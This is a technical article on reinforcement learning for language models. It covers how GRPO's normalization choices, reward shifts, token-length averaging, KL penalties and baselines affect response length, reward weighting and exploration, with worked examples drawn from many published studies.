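Removing the division helped with noisy scores, as Li and colleagues expected, though the 7-point gap on Arena-Hard is somewhat uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. They also removed the division from runs that rewarded answers for differing from the rest of their group. The number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark rose from 3.35 to 5.49, while the creative writing win rate fell by 0.9 points. These runs are harder to interpret because subtracting the group's mean, even without dividing, changes the objective when a reward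 depends on the other answers, as Gao and colleagues proved.

With clean 0/1 rewards, dividing by the spread of rewards helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model and made no measurable difference to the two larger models in the table. The gains appeared after about 100 of the 500 iterations, once success rates varied more across prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model, one of those two, already solved 68 percent of the training problems at the start, so few prompts still produced groups with both right and wrong answers, and those prompts had similar success rates. On a harder training set, with only one run per method, the run that used the division finished about 6 points ahead on AMC, a mathematics competition.

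These experiments could detect only large effects, because the group size limits how much the division can reweight prompts. In a mixed group of eight, the factor 1/standard deviation ranges from 2.0 to 3.0, so the division can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as much as another. The Adam optimizer also cancels most of any factor that all prompts share.

### Group statistics and batch statistics

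Engineers can keep the group's mean as the baseline but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so dividing can't give hard prompts more weight than middling ones. Dividing still adapts the step size as training proceeds.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without dividing by the batch standard deviation of rewards, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It used easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each. On easy problems, removing the division made training more stable and more effective. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing it made little difference.

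The harm on easy problems seems to come from larger update steps. As the model learns to solve the problems, almost every reward becomes 1. At a success rate of 99 percent, the batch standard deviation is 0.10, so dividing by it multiplies every update by 10, compared with 2 at a success rate of 50 percent. Because all prompts share this factor, it doesn't change their relative weights within the batch.

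Liu and colleagues found that subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group's standard deviation, at both model sizes. With Ge and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, the group's standard deviation did better by 1.1 to 2.6 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model's training problems, the two versions scored 85.9 and 85.4 percent, which is within the variation between random seeds. The studies used different models, problems and batch sizes, so neither shows that one divisor is better in general.

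Liu and colleagues also report that batch statistics give steadier improvement when the reward scale is large. This doesn't follow from the formula, because a constant factor in the rewards cancels whether the statistics come from a group or a batch. The difference may come from the small ε in the denominator or from chance variation between runs.

### Rewards with several parts

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the goal more when the reward is a sum. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting adds 0.1. In a group of eight, four answers are correct, and two of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones are well formatted. The standard deviation of the total rewards is about 0.50, so correctness raises an answer's advantage by 1.99 and formatting by 0.20.

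Later in training, all eight answers are correct and four are well formatted. The totals are 1.1 and 1.0, and their standard deviation is 0.05. Good formatting now raises the advantage by 2.00, as much as correctness did before. If only one answer is badly formatted, its advantage is −2.65, so it is penalized more heavily than a wrong answer was in the mixed group. Without the division, good formatting would have raised the advantage by 0.1 in every case.

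This does no harm if the model has nothing else to learn from the prompt. But all prompts update the same network, and the model may still be failing on other prompts in the batch. Formatting updates on solved prompts then get as much weight as correctness updates on unsolved ones, although the developer made formatting worth a tenth as much as correctness.

Two papers describe other problems with normalizing a sum of rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, points out that the component with the highest variance can dominate the advantage, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that components which move in opposite directions can shrink the shared standard deviation towards zero, which amplifies noise. For example, long correct answers might earn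 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while short wrong ones earn 0 and 0.98. If a group contains four of each, GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Raising the short answers' brevity reward from 0.98 to 1.02 reverses the signs.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes standardizing each reward separately within the group and adding the results:

Aᵢ = Σₖ ( rᵢₖ − meanₖ ) / stdₖ,

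where k runs over the rewards. A further normalization over the batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. The paper illustrates the difference with two answers and two 0/1 rewards. If the better answer earns one more reward than the other, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If it earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives the same advantages, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41. (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by the number of answers minus one.)

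Separate standardization also removes any weight a developer has built into the raw rewards. Multiplying the formatting reward by 0.1 has no effect, because its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The developer has to apply the weight after standardizing. With a weight of 0.1, formatting then gives the group of eight correct answers advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, while correctness still gives an evenly split group +1 and −1. The batch normalization preserves this ratio of ten to one.

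GDPO applies GRPO's difficulty weighting to each reward separately. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that summing rewards before standardizing them gives two answers with equal totals the same advantage, and shows that standardizing each reward separately generally doesn't. For example, a group of eight answers might contain one that is correct but badly formatted, four that are well formatted but wrong, and three that are neither correct nor well formatted. If the two rewards count equally, each of the first five answers earns a total of 1. Under GDPO, with the standard deviation computed as in GRPO, the correct answer gets 2.65 − 1 = 1.65 and each well-formatted one gets −0.38 + 1 = 0.62, because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group.

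Standardizing each reward separately also doesn't protect against a reward that hardly varies. A brevity score that varies by a thousandth can get the same spread of advantages as correctness. The constant ε in the denominator suppresses such a reward only if the reward's standard deviation is no larger than ε, which is usually tiny.

Li and colleagues had earlier standardized a quality score and a diversity score separately before adding them. Training on the sum gave a length-controlled win rate of 53.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.7 percent for GRPO on quality alone. Training on the product of the two scores gave 55.2 percent and required no choice of weights, but that run also omitted the division by the standard deviation.

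### Runs matched for step size

An experiment that separates the two accounts has to hold the step size fixed and change only how much each prompt counts. Ge and colleagues came closest. They tried five learning rates for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported every method at the rate that suited the version without the division, so an unsuitable learning rate can't explain that version's lower scores. But the division still changed the relative size of individual steps and the relative weight of prompts at the same time.

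A cleaner comparison would run GRPO twice with the division, sampling prompts uniformly in one run and in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards in the other, as IS-GRPO does. Steps on each prompt would be the same size in both runs, but only the uniform run would favour hard and easy prompts. If the division matters mainly because it sets the step size, both runs should beat plain REINFORCE by similar margins. If it matters because it changes the goal, the runs should end up solving different prompts.

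The existing IS-GRPO run doesn't answer this question. It averaged 87.1 percent late in training, compared with 85.9 percent for GRPO and 86.1 percent without the division, but it also saved effort by rarely drawing prompts that the model had already solved. A fair test would give both runs the same number of mixed groups. A second pair of runs, both without the division, could pick prompts uniformly in one run and in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards in the other. The latter run would have GRPO's goal without its step sizes.

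The training set would have to include prompts that the model can't solve all at once, because otherwise both goals lead to the same endpoint. The groups would also have to be larger than eight. With 64 answers per prompt, the division can give one mixed group four times the weight of another.

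## How the sign of the reward affects length

Shifting rewards can change how long an episode lasts, because adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return of a T-step trajectory when γ = 1. Making all rewards positive therefore favours long episodes, and making them all negative favours ending them early.

Suppose a robot can finish a task in 10 steps for a reward of 1, wander until a time limit of 100 steps, or fall into a pit after 2 steps, which also ends the episode. The table gives the return for each behaviour.

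| Reward added to every step | Finish the task | Wander | Fall into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −10 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −20 | −0.4 |

Wandering becomes the best policy once the reward added per step exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. A small cost per step does no harm here, but if the cost exceeds 0.125, the robot does best by falling into the pit. In an endless task, adding the same constant to every reward would not change which policy is best.

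Adding a constant c to the reward once, at the end of an episode, does not favor longer or shorter episodes, because every return increases by c. A language model that earns −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one therefore has the same best policy as one that earns 0 and 1. A bonus of 0.001 per token, however, would favor longer answers, since 1,000 extra tokens would earn as much as a correct answer.

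Adding a single constant to the reward is safe only if γ equals 1 and every response receives the constant. At γ = 0.999, a final penalty of 0.5 counts as 0.18 after 1,000 tokens and 0.003 after 5,000, so the policy can reduce the penalty by writing a longer response. If the training code gives 0 to responses that hit the token limit, shifting the scores of finished answers to −1 and 0 gives hitting the limit the same reward as answering correctly.

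### Agents that avoid or seek death

If a designer forgets to score an ending, it usually counts as 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and that no computer could run. Under AIXI's hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no action. They proved that this kind of death affects the agent's choices exactly as a permanent state with reward 0 would.

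If an agent receives a reward of 0.6 for each step it stays alive and death has a value of 0, the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the reward for staying alive to −0.4 per step but leaves the value of death at 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues proved both results for an agent that knows its environment. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above 0. When rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

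This is consistent with the rule that positive affine transformations preserve preferences, because the designer shifted every reward except the implicit one for death. Giving death an explicit reward of −1 would restore the original behaviour.

The theorems prove less about an agent that has to learn. AIXI only observes its own survival, so its estimate of the risk along its actual path shrinks towards zero, even in a dangerous environment. It can still assign a high probability of death to an action it has never tried.

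### Survival bias and termination bias

Implemented imitation learning systems have shown the same two behaviours. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the policy receives a reward that increases with D. Researchers have commonly used −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared both with log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign. All three increase with D, so they rank single actions identically, but at D = 0.5 they equal 0.69, −0.69 and 0 respectively.

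Suppose an expert action earns a reward of 1, any other action earns 0, and the expert's last action ends the episode. With discount factor γ, an agent that finishes immediately gets a return of 1. An agent that delays the last action by alternating indefinitely between other actions and expert ones gets γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). This is higher than 1 when γ exceeds 0.618, and about 50 at γ = 0.99. If the other actions earn −1 instead, alternating gives −1/(1 + γ), or about −0.5 at γ = 0.99, so the agent does better to finish.

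Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. Only success ends the episode in Empty and DoorKey, but in the other three, opening the wrong door or touching lava also ends it. They also tried constant rewards, which contain no information about the expert. The table gives success rates in percent over 60 episodes, 20 for each of three random seeds.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
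|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment. With the constant negative reward, the agent solved Empty every time, although it learned nothing from the expert. These results are strong evidence that the sign alone can determine the behaviour. The evidence against a learned negative reward is weaker. In GoToDoor, it led to shorter episodes and slightly fewer successes than the neutral reward, and even the largest gap in successes, in DistShift, was about seven episodes out of 60.

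The zero point of the neutral reward is also a design choice. If D stays above 0.5 in states away from the goal, the policy still gets positive reward for each step it lingers there.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can be biased in opposite directions, toward longer or shorter episodes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test with three states, in which an agent either moves between two of them until time runs out or enters the third and ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the +1 version and did worse than random on the −1 version. A third implementation did the reverse. On a task where longer episodes score better, a bias toward longer episodes would raise the score and could be mistaken for skill.

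### Averaging over tokens

A language model that earns one score per response should be immune to all this. Yet the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took the growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that part of it comes from a division in the loss. (They are a different team from the one behind *Tricks or Traps?*.)

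GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. For a response y with advantage A and |y| tokens, the update is

(A / |y|) ∇log π(y).

At an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

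Dividing by the response length |y| also means that subtracting a baseline b from the reward can change the expected gradient. The baseline now contributes −b/|y|, which depends on the sampled response and so no longer averages out. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer would have zero weight at any length. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which gives wrong answers negative weights, and the division makes those weights depend on length.

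Suppose a policy gives equal probability to one correct answer and two wrong ones. The table shows the average change in each answer's log-probability before normalization. It leaves out the standard deviation, which scales all three changes equally.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Change without length division | Change with it, times 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | +0.67 | +0.22 | +0.90 |
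| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.33 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

With the division, training slightly favours the long wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces |y| with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using questions from the MATH dataset, 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty. Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, but under Dr. GRPO they did not grow out of control. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its reasoning performance was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave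 similar results.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length division. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to hard prompts, which could also affect length.

Liu and colleagues also checked the PPO code in five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published objective sums over tokens without dividing by length, but all five divided by it. Liu and colleagues suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so an average differs from a sum only by a constant factor. Papers that reported that responses grew longer under PPO may therefore have had the same bias as GRPO.

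They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

Another common fix is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the group then has the same divisor, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one to the same prompt.

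### Which answers cause the growth

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Response length hardly changed when training only raised the probability of the model's own correct answers. When training also lowered the probability of wrong answers, the model's later wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, as they did under GRPO.

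Samineni and colleagues attribute the preference for length to giving every token equal credit combined with dividing by response length. Equal credit alone can't create a systematic preference, because without the division the gradient is A ∇log π(y), the ordinary policy gradient for the whole response.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that the division isn't the whole explanation either. Mu, Zeng and colleagues trained one model only on wrong answers and another only on correct ones, then limited both to 8,192 tokens in testing. A larger drop in accuracy suggests that a model depended more on long responses. With GRPO's length division, the limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong answers and 3.8 points for the other. Without the division, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points, so the gap between the models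 narrowed only from 1.5 to 1.2 points.

### Whether negative rewards lengthen answers under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, claim more generally that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive, if λ, the parameter that controls how far credit spreads back from the end of a response, is below 1.

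Their argument starts from the last token, where the residual is R = r − V, the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. They assume that all the earlier residuals are small. Generalized advantage estimation passes R back with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20 at λ = 0.95. Averaged over T tokens, the loss is then roughly

−R / (T(1 − λ)).

With R = −0.2, the PPO loss is 0.004 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0004 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours the longer response because its loss is lower.

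To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer during training as the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the increase in length.

But the effect on length depends on whether the gradient makes the model less likely to produce the token that ends a response. A lower loss is not in itself an incentive to write more, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens in responses already written and can't lower the loss by making those responses longer. The formula makes the loss fall with T in any case, so the correlation would also appear if something else lengthened the responses.

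If the reward is −0.5 and the critic predicts −0.3 everywhere, the end token has an advantage of −0.2. The table shows the advantages of earlier tokens.

| Token | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| End of response | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 tokens earlier | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| 50 tokens earlier | −0.2 | −0.015 |
| 100 tokens earlier | −0.2 | −0.001 |

At any point where the model might stop, stopping has an advantage of −0.2. At λ = 0.95, writing another 50 tokens before stopping has an advantage of only −0.015 at that point, so the update moves probability from stopping to continuing. At λ = 1, both choices have an advantage of −0.2, and an advantage shared by all actions cancels out of the average update. Standardizing the advantages over a batch strengthens the pressure to continue. In a batch of such 5,000-token responses, the end token's advantage is about 22 standard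 deviations below the mean, however small the critic's error.

The gradient therefore supports Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion in this case, but because of the critic's error, not the sign of the reward. If the critic correctly predicted −0.5, every residual would be 0 and the pressure on length would vanish. If it predicted −0.6, the end token would have an advantage of +0.1, and responses would shorten despite the negative reward. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic starts near zero and lags behind the true return. If so, its error usually has the same sign as the reward, and shifting the reward can affect length by moving the target away from the critic's first predictions. A critic that starts with accurate predictions should largely avoid this.

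In Fatemi and colleagues' runs at λ = 1, responses to four problems that the model could sometimes solve still shortened, though far more slowly than at λ = 0.95. The spread of credit can't explain this, so it isn't the only cause of shortening. Another may be the PPO loss assumed in their analysis, which is averaged over tokens and so favours short correct answers. Long answers are also wrong more often. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the starting model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so training that raises accuracy could shorten responses even without a bias in the loss.

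The same facts make the paper's most practical result harder to interpret. Two distilled reasoning models went through a short second phase of PPO on eight mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a missing one. Across four benchmarks, average length fell by 54 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose slightly because a gain on general science questions outweighed drops of 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. The method shortens responses without a length penalty, but the result doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

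### The dispute over the length division

Fatemi and colleagues also reject Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so the loss doesn't shrink with length. This is true of the loss value, which stays near −A. But Liu and colleagues' argument is about the gradient, where each token's weight is A/|y|.

Fatemi and colleagues instead offer a theorem about the end token under GRPO, which states that when the advantage is negative, lowering the end token's probability reduces the loss. The same is true of every other token in the response, including the ones that prolonged it, so the theorem doesn't establish a preference for longer answers. To establish one, we have to compare stopping with continuing. Suppose a model can stop at token 500 or go on to token 1,000, and is wrong either way. Without the length division,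 both choices have a weight of −1 and the average update favours neither. With it, stopping has a weight of −0.002 and continuing has −0.001, so the update favours continuing, which supports Liu and colleagues on this point.

If continuing makes a correct answer more likely, the ordinary policy gradient favours longer responses even without any division.

### Reward models that prefer long text

Responses can also lengthen because the reward itself is higher for longer ones. No correction to the loss removes this effect, since the policy is increasing the reward it was trained on.

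In the classic study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B, an early open model, with PPO on three sets of human or synthetic preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. On the other two datasets, 27 and 53 percent remained.

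One experiment replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated panel of judges preferred the resulting policy to the initial model in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for ordinary PPO. The panel itself may have favoured longer responses.

Changes to PPO reduced the growth in length. Standardizing the rewards lowered the average length to 128 tokens, and tripling the KL penalty lowered it to 120. The two runs also ended with almost the same reward, which suggests that standardization may have worked mainly by strengthening the penalty relative to the score. Correcting the reward model was harder. Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation between length and score on WebGPT but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance.

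The problem also appeared in later models. In Fu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, PPO on an unshaped reward more than doubled the average response length, and standardizing the reward made responses even longer.

A 0/1 check of the final answer doesn't reward length itself, so Singhal and colleagues' explanation can't account for why responses get longer in models trained only on such checks.

### The KL penalty as a cost per token

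In PPO, the KL penalty enters the reward at every token, so it can act like a negative reward per step. Suppose the KL coefficient β is 0.05 and the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is 0.01 per token. Each token lowers the total reward by 0.0005, so 1,000 extra tokens lower it by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. A policy that has moved away from the reference model can reduce this penalty by writing less.

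The policy can reduce the KL penalty by moving back toward the reference policy, as well as by changing the length of its responses. At the optimal policy, the penalty no longer creates pressure on length, because two responses with the same reward have the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy, whatever their lengths.

This makes one of Fatemi and colleagues' results hard to explain. When they trained GRPO on the four unsolvable problems, all the rewards were equal, so only the KL penalty could affect the policy. Responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest this happened because short responses incur a smaller penalty. But the exact penalty is lowest when the policy matches the reference model, which wrote long responses. The collapse probably happened because of how the algorithm estimated or averaged the penalty, or because the policy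 had already drifted from the reference.

### Length penalties under standardization

Developers who want shorter answers often reward brevity directly. One 2025 method multiplies the reward of a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. According to *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), when every answer in a GRPO group is correct, the discount creates tiny differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into full-size advantages.

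The table shows the effect for groups of eight answers and γ = 0.9999.

| Group | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Mean subtracted, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and four wrong, all with 1,000 tokens | 0.905 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.45 and −0.45 |
| All correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,010 | 0.9048 and 0.9039 | +1 and −1 | +0.0005 and −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, saving ten tokens on a solved problem counts as much as getting an unsolved one right. The weight of the small formatting bonus in the earlier example grew in the same way.

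Other 2025 methods place the length term elsewhere. As Kassenaar and colleagues summarize them, GRPO-LEAD standardizes length within the group, which makes a spread of ten tokens count as much as a spread of a thousand. GRPO-λ applies its decay after standardizing the rewards. If every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are therefore still zero, so length differences aren't amplified, but the policy also has no incentive to shorten those answers.

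Mu and colleagues, by contrast, applied length pressure only on prompts where the model was already succeeding, with at least 75 percent correct answers. Each correct answer received a bonus or penalty equal to its distance from the average length, divided by a fixed 500 tokens and limited to between −0.5 and +1. (According to their text, shorter answers score higher, but the printed formula has the opposite sign.) A correct answer therefore always scores at least 0.5, more than a wrong one. The fixed divisor keeps the effect of a ten-token difference small in a group with both correct and wrong answers, but when every answer is correct, GRPO's standardization still expands it to full size.

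Training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the length reward and a limit of 8,192 tokens reduced average length by 25.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the limit alone. Mu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to the original. They stopped after 400 updates because further training hurt performance. This would be expected if small savings in length kept producing large updates, but they did not test that explanation.

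Kassenaar and colleagues remedy this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing, as in the last column of the table. Correctness then still counts a thousand times as much as saving ten tokens. The drawback is that the discount now affects how much each prompt counts. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens, a correct answer earns only 0.37, and an evenly split group has advantages of ±0.18 instead of ±0.45.

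The paper's own method avoids this drawback on hard problems by letting the model choose how long to reason. The first token of each response selects one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 in the quickest mode and 1.2 in the short mode, and falls with length in both. In the long mode, it is 1 at any length. For correct answers, the quickest mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, the short mode from there to about 3,000, and the long mode beyond that.

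On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 2,811 tokens, down from 4,796, and its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent across three seeds. The method also strictly limits tokens in the two brief modes and adds a term that keeps all three modes in use, so the shorter responses can't be attributed to the missing division alone.

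## How shifting and curving the reward affects exploration

A policy explores when it tries actions that don't currently look best, in case one of them is better. It learns only from the actions it takes, so if it stops exploring too soon, it can miss the best action. Shifting or curving the reward can change how soon it stops, even when the best policy stays the same.

### Baselines and commitment

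Adding 2 to the example scores of 6, 2 and −1 makes them all positive: 8, 4 and 1. Suppose a policy has one parameter (a logit) for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to e^logit. All three answers start at one third, and training subtracts no baseline. If the policy samples C, the worst answer, C's reward is still positive, so a step of size 0.1 raises its probability from 33 to 36 percent. If training first subtracts the mean reward of 4.33, the same sample lowers C's probability to 26 percent.

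The average update is the same with or without a baseline. Without one, samples of A and B lower C's probability by more, on average, than samples of C raise it. But an actual run depends on the samples it happens to draw, and a few unlucky ones early on can determine the final policy.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that noise alone doesn't explain this effect. They used the natural policy gradient, which in this setting changes the sampled action's logit by

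step size × (reward − baseline) / π(action),

so rare actions cause large steps. Their problem had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started by choosing the worthless one 88 percent of the time. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one produce equally noisy updates. Chung and colleagues ran each baseline 15 times. With the lower baseline, the policy soon chose almost the same action every time, and in some runs that was the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, every run reached the best action, though sometimes slowly.

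Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the second-best action. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then makes the policy more likely to choose it again. For this problem, Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline with higher variance guarantees that learning reaches the best policy, while the minimum-variance baseline doesn't.

In a simpler test, the two actions were worth 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the worthless action counted as a gain of 1. As the step size increased across three values, the share of runs that got stuck on the worthless action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because sampling the worthless action then lowers its probability.

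### How fast a policy can safely commit

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures this tendency with a "committal rate". If the policy samples the same action at every step, and the total probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/tᵅ after t steps, that action's committal rate is α. They prove that an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if this rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

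A policy gets stuck on an action if it never samples a different one again. If its chance of trying a different action is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the probability that it never does so over T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows. If the chance instead halves at each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the probability that it never tries a different action is 29 percent.

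With positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, while the natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast, so its rate is infinite. The natural policy gradient always finds the best action quickly when the gradients are exact, so its failure comes from sampling. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why PPO, which researchers often interpret as a form of natural gradient, gives such different results with different random seeds.

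Raising the baseline helps only up to a point. If it exceeds the best reward, the natural gradient makes every sampled action less likely, and the policy never converges. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that using the policy's current average reward as the baseline avoids this problem, given suitable step sizes. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the paper concludes that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

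### Shifts as starting values

Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate, respond to shifts for another reason. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values to neural networks. In an endless task, adding c to every reward raises all the correct values by c/(1 − γ). A new network outputs about 0 for every action regardless of the shift, so its initial estimates become lower by c/(1 − γ) relative to the correct values.

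At γ = 0.99, adding −0.1 to every reward lowers the correct values by 10. An action that was worth 1 is now worth −9, but the network still predicts about 0 for actions the agent hasn't tried. As the agent learns the lower values of familiar actions, the untried ones look better and it tries them. If the shift is +0.1 instead, the agent learns that familiar actions are worth about 11, so it avoids the untried ones.

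In a maze with a reward only at the goal, shifting the reward down helped Q-learning more than occasional random moves or bonuses for rarely visited states did. An agent has to visit a state before it can collect such a bonus, but the shift makes the starting values relatively high, which draws the agent to states it hasn't visited yet. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the shift also acts as a penalty for each step, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger incentive to finish.

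Sun and colleagues also found that upward shifts improved several existing algorithms for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. An agent in this setting can't check whether an untried action is as good as the network predicts, so it benefits from being cautious.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. To get an effect like that of shifting the reward in language models, researchers change the baseline or give right and wrong answers different weights. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 trains the model only on its right answers, and a baseline of 1 only on its wrong ones. If p is the model's total probability of giving a right answer, the average update is ∇p in both cases, because raising p is the same as lowering the probability of a wrong answer.

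In practice the results differ. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH with eight answers per problem. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@256, the percentage solved in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
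|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers gave nearly the same pass@1 on MATH as GRPO and preserved the original model's pass@256. Training only on right answers lowered pass@256 by almost 6 points. The differences on AIME are less certain because the competition has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

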